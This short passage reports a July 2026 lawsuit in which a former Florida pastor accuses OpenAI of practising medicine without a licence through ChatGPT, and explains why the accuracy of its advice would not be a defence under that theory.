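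In a lawsuit filed in July 2026, Scott Winters, a former pastor from Florida, accuses OpenAI of the unauthorized practice of medicine through ChatGPT, according to Op-Med's *What Happens When Chatbots Give Medical Advice?*. If a court accepted that theory, ChatGPT's accuracy would be no defence, because practising medicine without a licence is illegal however accurate the diagnoses are.
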